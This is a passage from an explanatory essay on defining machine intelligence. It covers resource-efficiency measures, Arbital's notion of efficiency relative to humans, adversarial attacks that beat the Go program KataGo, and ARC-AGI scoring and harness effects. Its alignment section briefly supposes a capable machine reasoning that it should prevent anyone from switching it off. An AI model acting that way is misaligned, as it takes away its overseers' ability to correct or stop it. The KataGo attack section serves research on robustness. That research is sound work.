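"Efficient" here means using few resources. Evolution works across many domains, producing both the bee and the beaver, but it needed 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that ranked human engineers above natural selection, since they would build far better things than biology if they had as much time and as many experiments. He first suggested dividing the bits of optimization power a system achieves by the resources it uses.

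The idea spread beyond his own posts to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), which defines general intelligence as the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) cites a related definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Wang makes limited resources part of the definition, whereas Legg and Hutter treated them as a fact about the world that a definition can leave out.

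In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adapted Legg and Hutter's formal measure to systems that, like people, are partly general and partly specialized. He replaced their weights, which depend on program length, with weights the examiner chooses for the importance of each environment and of each goal within it. This avoids the dispute about reference machines because the examiner explicitly decides what matters.

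Goertzel then divided by cost. As he restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the resource-adjusted measure is

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × η(Q) × V ÷ Q

In this formula, ν is the weight of the environment μ, and γ is the weight of the goal g in that environment. The term τ is 1 if the period T is a sensible length of time for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. For example, τ would be 0 for a ten-year plan judged after a week. V is how well the agent is expected to do. Q is the quantity of resources it consumes, combining time, memory and energy, and η is the probability that it consumes that much. The sum covers every combination of environment, goal, period and quantity.

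### Why a ratio goes wrong

Dividing optimization power by the resources used, much as people rate cars by miles per gallon, gives strange results for intelligence. Suppose one device achieves 10 bits with 1 unit of computation, and another achieves 30 bits with 100 units. The first scores 10 bits per unit and the second 0.3, so by this ratio the first is more than thirty times as intelligent, even though 10 bits means finding the best of about a thousand options and 30 bits means finding the best of about a billion.

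Being able to run the cheap device a hundred times for the same money does little to justify the ratio. If each run lands at random somewhere in the top thousandth of the options, the best result of a hundred runs will be roughly a hundred times rarer than a typical one. A factor of a hundred is between 6 and 7 bits, so the device ends up with about 17.

| Device | Bits in one run | Units used | Bits per unit | Bits with a budget of 100 units |
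|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 1 | 10 | About 17 |
| Expensive | 30 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

Bits grow more slowly than the resources needed to achieve them. For a system that searches at random, each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries, so the ratio of bits to resources falls as its results improve. A timer that turns on a light achieves one bit with almost no resources, and its ratio can exceed that of any chess engine. Goertzel's formula has the same weakness even though it doesn't use bits. On a single task, a program that succeeds 1% of the time using 0.001 units of resources scores 10, while one that always succeeds using 1 unit scores 1. Under such a measure, making trivial devices use fewer resources could count as progress.

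Hanson objected at the time that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed using a production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that his ratio was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but the second is probably much better designed. He settled for calling one system more intelligent than another if it performs better with the same resources, and accepted that this might leave some pairs of systems unranked.

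An examiner can put this into practice by giving both systems the same budget of 100 units and comparing what they achieve. The device that needs more resources wins, 30 bits to 17. With a budget of 1 unit, the other device would win because the first could not finish. Both results are valid, so the examiner should report the budget or, better, test at several budgets and plot the results. The resulting curve is close to Hanson's production function.

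Goertzel mentions that one could avoid choosing a budget by treating success and each kind of resource use as separate goals. This amounts to a dominance rule, which cannot rank the two devices because one uses fewer resources and the other gets better results.

It is harder to set an equal budget for a program and a person than for two programs on the same computer. The examiner could give both the same amount of time, money or energy, but a program that wins on one basis may lose on another. She also has to decide whether to count the program's training and, if so, whether to count a grandmaster's childhood learning. She could use market prices to convert everything into money, but Yudkowsky objected that prices reflect the judgment of whoever sets them. Prices can't be used to measure the intelligence of the economy as a whole, because a more intelligent system might value the same resources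 quite differently.

### When human advice adds nothing

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines efficiency without measuring the machine's resources. A system is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The definition has one part for estimates and another for choices.

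An efficient system's estimates can be wrong, but you cannot know in which direction. A weather forecaster who is always two degrees too high fails this test, because anybody can subtract two, but one who misses by two degrees a day, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, may pass. Arbital uses the stock market as its model. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month, and people are rightly skeptical of anyone who claims they can.

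To be efficient relative to you in its choices, a system must choose a plan that serves its goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. Arbital illustrates this with a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose somebody predicts that the machine will follow a certain plan, but you can see another that would make more paperclips. If the machine is efficient relative to you, it probably won't follow the first plan. If it does, either your plan has a flaw you missed or the first plan is better than it looks.

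Whether a machine is efficient relative to people depends on which people. Arbital advises an ordinary player to regard a modern chess program as efficient relative to her, since it will make no mistake she could recognize. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might be less sure. For a superintelligence, the reference group is everyone, including every human organization. The "human obsolescence" definition, which Genewein and colleagues reject, comes close to this, with a large group of people as the advisers.

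Companies fail the test because outsiders can often see how they could do better. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other policy that many outsiders had long considered a mistake but had no way to correct. Arbital therefore concludes that corporations are not superintelligences, however much they produce. Bostrom had also excluded companies, but because they do badly in some fields.

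A program is efficient relative to people if it never makes a mistake they can identify, even if it is only slightly better than they are. One blind spot that people can see is enough to disqualify a program that is vastly better on average.

### Why alignment writers use it

Much alignment research involves predicting what a very capable machine would do, without one to observe. Assuming that the machine is efficient relative to people makes some predictions possible, because it would then find any opportunity that a person would find. If a person can work out that the machine would better achieve its goals by acquiring money or by preventing anyone from switching it off, the machine can work that out too. The assumption also makes it quick to reject bad predictions. Anyone who predicts that the machine will choose a poor option has to explain why it would miss a better one that they found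 themselves within minutes.

A commenter on the Arbital entry thought the concept was too strong for most purposes. The commenter argued that neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value changes in kind when the system becomes better than people in every way, and that systems better in some ways and worse in others could already cause most of the effects people discuss. The commenter granted that it becomes harder for people to do anything useful once a system crosses that threshold. Someone replied that writers do often assume more efficiency than their conclusions need, but that one should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power. The concept may therefore be a poor warning of danger, since the danger could come earlier, but still a good definition of when human judgment has nothing left to add.

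Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient relative to people. The commenter argued that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own mistakes, so it could predict any error that people could, and would then correct it. The proof is valid if one accepts that premise, but accepting it already means accepting most of the conclusion. A machine can be far better than people at a task and still be worse than they are at noticing when it is about to fail.

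Yudkowsky returned to the definition of intelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as much more capable than any person at almost every steering and prediction problem where there is room to do much better. Steering and prediction correspond to Arbital's choices and estimates, but the requirement is different, because a machine could get much better results than any person while still making an occasional mistake that a person could point out.

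### A ladder of levels

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* arranges these ideas as a series of levels within a domain and illustrates most of them with an example from a board game.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a master |
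| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, or wins in ways they don't understand | Arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
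| Optimal | Nobody could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

The levels do not always come in this order. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect program is optimal without being superhuman. Arbital also allows for a machine that shocks the masters with its play but still sometimes makes moves they can see are wrong. Such a machine would be strongly superhuman without being efficient relative to people. If that is possible, "efficient" is not really a level between the other two, since a system can reach the higher one without ever being efficient.

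The dates are rough. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess, records that David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by 4.5 to 1.5, though a computer beat a master for the first time in that match. The program Cray Blitz had a master's rating by 1981, so it is odd to call the chess programs of 1986 clearly weaker than a master. Other programs beat grandmasters in 1988. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, so it was well short of always winning.

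### Human partners in chess

By 2005, chess programs could beat nearly everyone, but people who knew when to trust which program could still improve a team's play. Kasparov had promoted "advanced" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, after losing to Deep Blue. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, he described a 2005 online tournament that was open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers at once won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who had stronger programs. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines.

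Arbital suggests that mixed teams of people and machines were starting to lose to machines alone by around 2016. It marks this claim as needing a citation and bases it partly on the lack of recent news about advanced chess. One can say with confidence only that people could still help in 2005 and that their help had lost most of its value a decade or so later.

Fixing the date more precisely would be hard. The fair experiment is a long match between an engine and the same engine with a human partner, with equal time and hardware for both sides. Most games at the highest level are draws, so it would take a great many games to detect whether the human helped or hurt slightly.

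Arbital's two entries also differ on whether chess programs have reached this level. One puts them at about the level where human advice adds nothing. According to the other, even modern programs are not so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Both could be right. Suppose a grandmaster overrules an engine ten times, correctly twice and wrongly eight times. The engine would have done better without him, so his advice has no value on balance. But in two cases he saw something the engine missed. Under the strict definition, the engine is efficient relative to him only if he has no reliable way to tell those two cases from the other eight.

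### How a superhuman Go program lost

Go provides a clear example of a mistake that people can predict. KataGo is a freely available program that learned the game mainly by playing against itself, and with enough computing time for each move it is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, so the second program could play it repeatedly and learn from what worked. The second program only had to find positions that KataGo handled badly, whereas an ordinary Go program learns to play well against strong opponents in general.

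The team's first attacker, presented in November 2022, won more than 99% of its games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, at a point where the scoring rules favored the attacker. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker, even though the attacker beat KataGo and KataGo beat the amateurs. No single scale of Go strength can represent these results, because each player would have to rank above itself.

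Some Go players dismissed the result as a trick of the scoring rules, which differ from those people normally use. Wang and colleagues then developed an attack that was harder to dismiss, winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders on the board. KataGo misjudges the safety of its stones in a kind of large formation that rarely arises in normal play. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

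Human experts learned the method well enough to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games this way. He won because he knew about one mistake the programs make, not because he had become stronger than the world's best professionals, who have no chance against these programs in an ordinary game.

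KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of the kind that had fooled it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. An attacker won 91% of the time against the version with extra training on the difficult positions. The second defense trained an attacker and a defender against each other in alternating rounds, and a new attacker beat the resulting defender 81% of the time. The third used a different type of neural network in the program, and an attacker beat it 78% of the time. Some of the defenses stopped the old attacks, but none stopped the newly trained attackers, and most of the attacks that worked were variations on the original weakness.

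KataGo is still superhuman by most standards despite these results. Suppose it wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against opponents who know the attack, and one opponent in a thousand knows it. Its overall win rate is still 99.8%. An examiner who averaged over opponents, as Legg and Hutter average over environments, would barely notice the weakness and would have no reason to put much weight on opponents who play so strangely.

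KataGo is nevertheless not efficient relative to people, in either its choices or its estimates. An expert who sees the dangerous formation taking shape can predict that the program will play the wrong move and can name a better one. A program that walks into a lost position has also rated that position too highly, and the expert can predict the direction of this error. A machine can therefore be superhuman on average without being efficient relative to people.

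The attack on KataGo also shows how hard it is to establish that a machine is efficient relative to people. Until the attack appeared, no one could have advised KataGo to guard against it, and a careful observer in 2021 might have concluded that people had nothing left to teach the program, though it already had the weakness. People found the weakness with the help of another program and a lot of computation, and could then exploit it unaided. Whether a system is efficient relative to people therefore depends on what people know at the time, and on whether "people" includes those who have studied the system with powerful tools.

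For alignment writers, the result means that a superhuman machine may still miss opportunities or dangers that a person would see. That gives human supervisors some hope of catching a mistake, but it also means that a machine with an excellent record may fail badly when someone searches for its weaknesses. Go is close to the best case for reliability, because the rules are fixed and the program far outplays everyone. If three deliberate defenses failed there, similar blind spots in messier domains would not be surprising.

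### Do people add value to AI?

Outside board games, the obvious test is to compare an AI system working alone with the same system working with people. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

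The experiments in this analysis came out between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so few of them used anything like a current language model. They are useful mainly for showing a pattern that resembles the history of chess. A human partner who knows less than the machine has to recognize when he is right, and people were often bad at that.

Later trials in medicine used language models. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored higher than those who had only the usual reference sources. But GPT-4 by itself scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so the trial found no sign that the doctors improved on the model's performance.

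Members of the public did much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The three language models in the study named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some left out important details when they described the problem to the model, and some did not follow the model's good suggestions. The loss came largely from the conversation between person and model, so the study does not show whether an expert who read the model's answers could have improved them.

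All of these studies compare averages, which can hide what a person could add to a model's answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects 6 mistakes but changes 6 right answers to wrong ones. The team also scores 80, so the doctor appears to add nothing. Yet her 6 corrections drew on knowledge the model lacked, and her advice would improve its score if anyone could work out when to take it. To find out whether the model is efficient relative to her, researchers would have to count her corrections and errors separately, then check on new cases whether she can predict which of her objections are sound. The Go experts passed that kind of test against KataGo by predicting which positions it would get wrong.

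## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

KataGo played millions of games against itself before it could beat professionals, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Optimization power measures the resulting play but not the practice it took. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence has to include the practice. In his view, skill is only the output of intelligence, and intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

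### Buying skill with data or built-in knowledge

A developer can make a program skillful by building in knowledge or supplying training data. Chollet pointed out that a developer with unlimited amounts of either could produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can hardly generalize beyond what it was prepared for. Its skill would then be evidence of the developer's effort rather than its own intelligence.

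Suppose the makers of the office system train it on ten million invoices until it makes no mistakes, and then the tax authority changes the form. A clerk can handle the new form after seeing two examples, while the system needs another million. Before the change, an examiner who counted correct invoices would have rated the system above the clerk, but Chollet would have rated the clerk higher because the clerk learns from fewer examples.

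His definition is relative to a scope, the set of tasks on which the examiner wants to compare systems. Priors are whatever a system has before it meets a task, whether evolution or a programmer put it there. Experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from the situations the system learned from, so it is zero if memorizing the examples is enough. In simplified form:

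intelligence ≈ average over the tasks in scope of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Two hypothetical systems each start with priors worth 0.1 and reach full skill, 1, at a new card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. One needs experience worth 0.2 to learn the game, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The other needs experience worth 5.9 and scores 0.6 ÷ 6, or 0.1. The first is twenty times as intelligent by this measure, although both play equally well. Nobody can calculate the real values exactly, because Chollet defined them using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did.

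Dividing by experience could give a high score to a trivial device that learns an easy skill from almost no data, much as dividing optimization power by resources gives a high score to a timer. Multiplying by generalization difficulty reduces this problem, because a skill that requires little generalization then adds little to the score.

### Learning as the whole of intelligence

Learning is one of the ten faculties on Google DeepMind's list, but Chollet treats it as the whole of intelligence. He measures it as a goal-based definition would, by results per unit of input. Other faculties count only as far as they help a system learn. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that a more intelligent system is automatically more general, because it can pick up a wider range of skills.

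Oddly, Chollet's definition would rank a surgeon who can no longer form new memories below all her former students, even if she still knows more medicine than they do. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems about right. The definition also changes what counts as progress. Training a model on the paperwork of a thousand more professions makes it more useful, but not more intelligent unless it also learns the next profession from less data.

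### The first two tests

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), which consists of puzzles on colored grids. In one puzzle, the test-taker sees several pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines, some forming closed loops, on a black background. The second is identical except that the cells inside the loops are yellow. The test-taker then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce the matching second grid. Test-takers have to infer the rule, which is different in every puzzle, so memorizing answers doesn't help.

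To solve the puzzle, a test-taker must be able to tell inside from outside. Chollet allowed this because it belongs to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful behavior. He tried to control for prior knowledge by using puzzles that require only these ideas.

For years AI systems did badly. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Large language models did worse, taking four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reposted. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had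 trained it on the public puzzles.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

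The test's designers doubt that these scores reflect learning alone. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. That is the color code ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Anyone can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. After millions of rounds, few of the private puzzles would still be new to the model. The designers believe something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. If they are right, developers raised their models' skill at ARC by training them on large numbers of similar puzzles, which Chollet designed the test to prevent.

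### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public set should not help much with them.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. At release, models were told only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to reply. They had to explore, work out how the game behaved, guess what counted as winning and plan a way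 to achieve it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as pictures of keys or green for "go". They also compared the games for similarity. If one program could solve two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

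A low ARC-AGI score does not show which ability a model lacks. The model might fail because it explores badly, forgets what it tried or can't plan, and someone using a faculty-based definition would want to know which.

### The human players

ARC Prize tested members of the public, who were not selected for their skill at puzzles, in 90-minute sessions at a dedicated center in San Francisco. They received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person played a game only once, because a second attempt would measure what they remembered instead of how fast they learned. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each game. A game could be included only if at least two people finished every level.

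ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

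ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets a separate baseline for each level. It ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the middle one. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. The system's score for the level is

(human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

Suppose four people complete level 4 of a five-level game, in 18, 22, 30 and 41 actions. The baseline is 30. A system that takes 36 actions scores (30 ÷ 36)², or 69%, and one that takes 60 scores 25%. Without the square, the second system would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for a system that needed twice as many actions as a person.

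A system that took 15 actions would score 400% by the formula, but ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115%. (*ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so level 4 makes up 4/15 of the score for this game and level 1 only 1/15. A system that completes just the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

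Because of that last cap, a system that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions. A full score therefore cannot show that a machine learns faster than people, or even that it matched them on every level. Suppose the system that used 36 actions on level 4 earned the maximum 115% on the other four levels. Its weighted average would be 103%, which the cap reduces to 100%, although it needed 20% more actions than the human baseline on one of the hardest levels. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as meaning that the AI equaled or beat the median on every level, which is slightly too strong under the current rule.

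The scoring rules were originally stricter. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. In the example, that baseline would be 22 actions, so the system that took 36 would score 37% instead of 69%. Each level's score was also capped at 100%, so beating the baseline on one level could not make up for a low score on another. ARC Prize relaxed both rules within weeks, after finding that one lucky choice early in a level could decide who set the baseline. It put the overall effect of the changes at half a percentage point for both people and AI, though the effect on a capable system could be larger, as the example shows.

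The baseline for each level also includes only the people who completed it, so on a hard level the machine is compared with the typical player among the few who finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A machine with a full score has therefore done much better than the average tester, but largely because the average tester gets stuck.

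### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 private games for commercial models. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize stopped a run once the model had used five times as many actions on a level as the median person, so any completed level would score about 4% or more. The models therefore completed hardly any levels.

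Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, but with a new prompt that invited the model to carry notes from one move to the next. According to posts quoted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize did not retest the earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Some of the early progress may therefore be due to the prompt. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A change of prompt is unlikely to explain much of such a large rise.

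Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
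| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older parts instead of dropping them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

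OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to compare models fairly.

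### Whose efficiency?

Changing harness helped Astra keep track of its reasoning but did not make it better at inferring rules. The Standard score is for a model that has to keep its own notes, and the adapter score is for the same model with OpenAI's memory software. As with the office system's file of notes, the question is whether to count a memory aid as part of the system being tested. An examiner with a goal-based definition would test whatever the customer gets, which here is closer to the model with the adapter. One with a faculty-based definition would say that the Standard harness mixes a test of learning with a test of memory.

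ARC Prize now reports both results. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the people in San Francisco remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next.

Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had in effect supplied part of the solution to the first game. ARC Prize has also published a program that scores 100% on all the public games without learning anything, by replaying the moves of human players.

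### Did Astra learn faster than people?

Because the score is capped at 100%, the evidence has to come from the action counts. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

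By this measure, Astra learned the games faster than the median person who finished them. This does not show that it learned faster than the best people. ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions anyone needed to complete each level on a first attempt, and beating those figures would be a much stronger result.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses, though many attempts failed. ARC Prize puts the human cost at less than a tenth of a cent if one counts only the electricity a brain would use. The designers had considered counting time, computation and risk, but decided to use the number of actions as a proxy for all three. Astra therefore uses experience more efficiently than people do, but money far less efficiently. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) stresses that, under this rule,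 a model can compute for any length of time between actions without losing points.

### Priors, training and the limits of puzzles

Core Knowledge is a human starting point, so a test built on it arguably favors minds like ours. A machine without a built-in notion of objects would score badly even if it learned everything else quickly. Chollet accepts this, arguing that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks and that a general AI should be compared with people on the basis of similar priors. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid a human reference point, but their rankings turned out to depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet's choice is at least open and easy to understand, though he gives up any claim to measure intelligence in general.

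People and models also perceive the games differently, since a person sees a picture and a model may get a long list of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning for success at ARC-AGI-3. If so, poor perception caused some of the early failures. ARC Prize replies that perception did not hold the models back, since Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game through the same interface once it had the right strategy. That result is good evidence about that game, but little evidence about the one where the model still scored zero.

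Training is harder to account for. Chollet's formula divides by everything a system brings to a task, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions within the game. A model may have played thousands of similar games during training, and its action count would not include them. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games secret, making them unlike the public ones, and limiting its official results to general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and it says only that it discounts such preparation "to the extent possible". Human players have a similar advantage, since most have probably played video games before. Astra's low action counts show that it needed little experience of each new game, but they don't show how much experience of games in general it already had.

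It is unclear how well performance on colored-grid games predicts performance on real tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the test the "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation" and argues that real tasks make the same demands. This argument is more convincing when a model fails, because a model that can't work out a simple game will probably struggle with an unfamiliar job. A model that succeeds may still struggle with the job for other reasons. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

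The games are also short. The median attempt by a human player lasted 7.4 minutes, while learning a language or a trade takes months or years, and much of the difficulty of that longer learning is in building on what one learned long before. The office system could get a full score on ARC-AGI-3 and still need someone to explain the invoices to it more than once.

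## A single score from ten human abilities: the 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI"

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Dawn Song and 31 colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. The office system would fail because long-term memory is one of the ten. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which psychologists built from a century of human test results.

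### How psychologists found the abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests.

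Some test scores correlate more strongly than others. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, number series and shape puzzles. Vocabulary and history correlate at 0.7, and so do number series and shape puzzles, but every other pair correlates at only 0.3. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. Two would be enough here, and a psychologist might name them knowledge and reasoning. Since people with more of one tend to have more of the other, a single general factor could explain the link between them. In real data, this general factor, known as g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's test performance.

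A factor summarizes how scores vary together, and psychologists still disagree about what causes g. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up as a factor, because it would cause no differences in scores.

Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have already acquired. His student John Horn added further broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 sets of test data, in which he arranged abilities in three layers, with general ability (g) at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, later combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. The combined model has about 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it explicitly or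 implicitly.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues reduced 16 broad abilities to ten by dropping six physical or sensory ones. This account is slightly too simple, since they also merged two kinds of knowledge and separated storing memories from retrieving them.

### The tests and the scores

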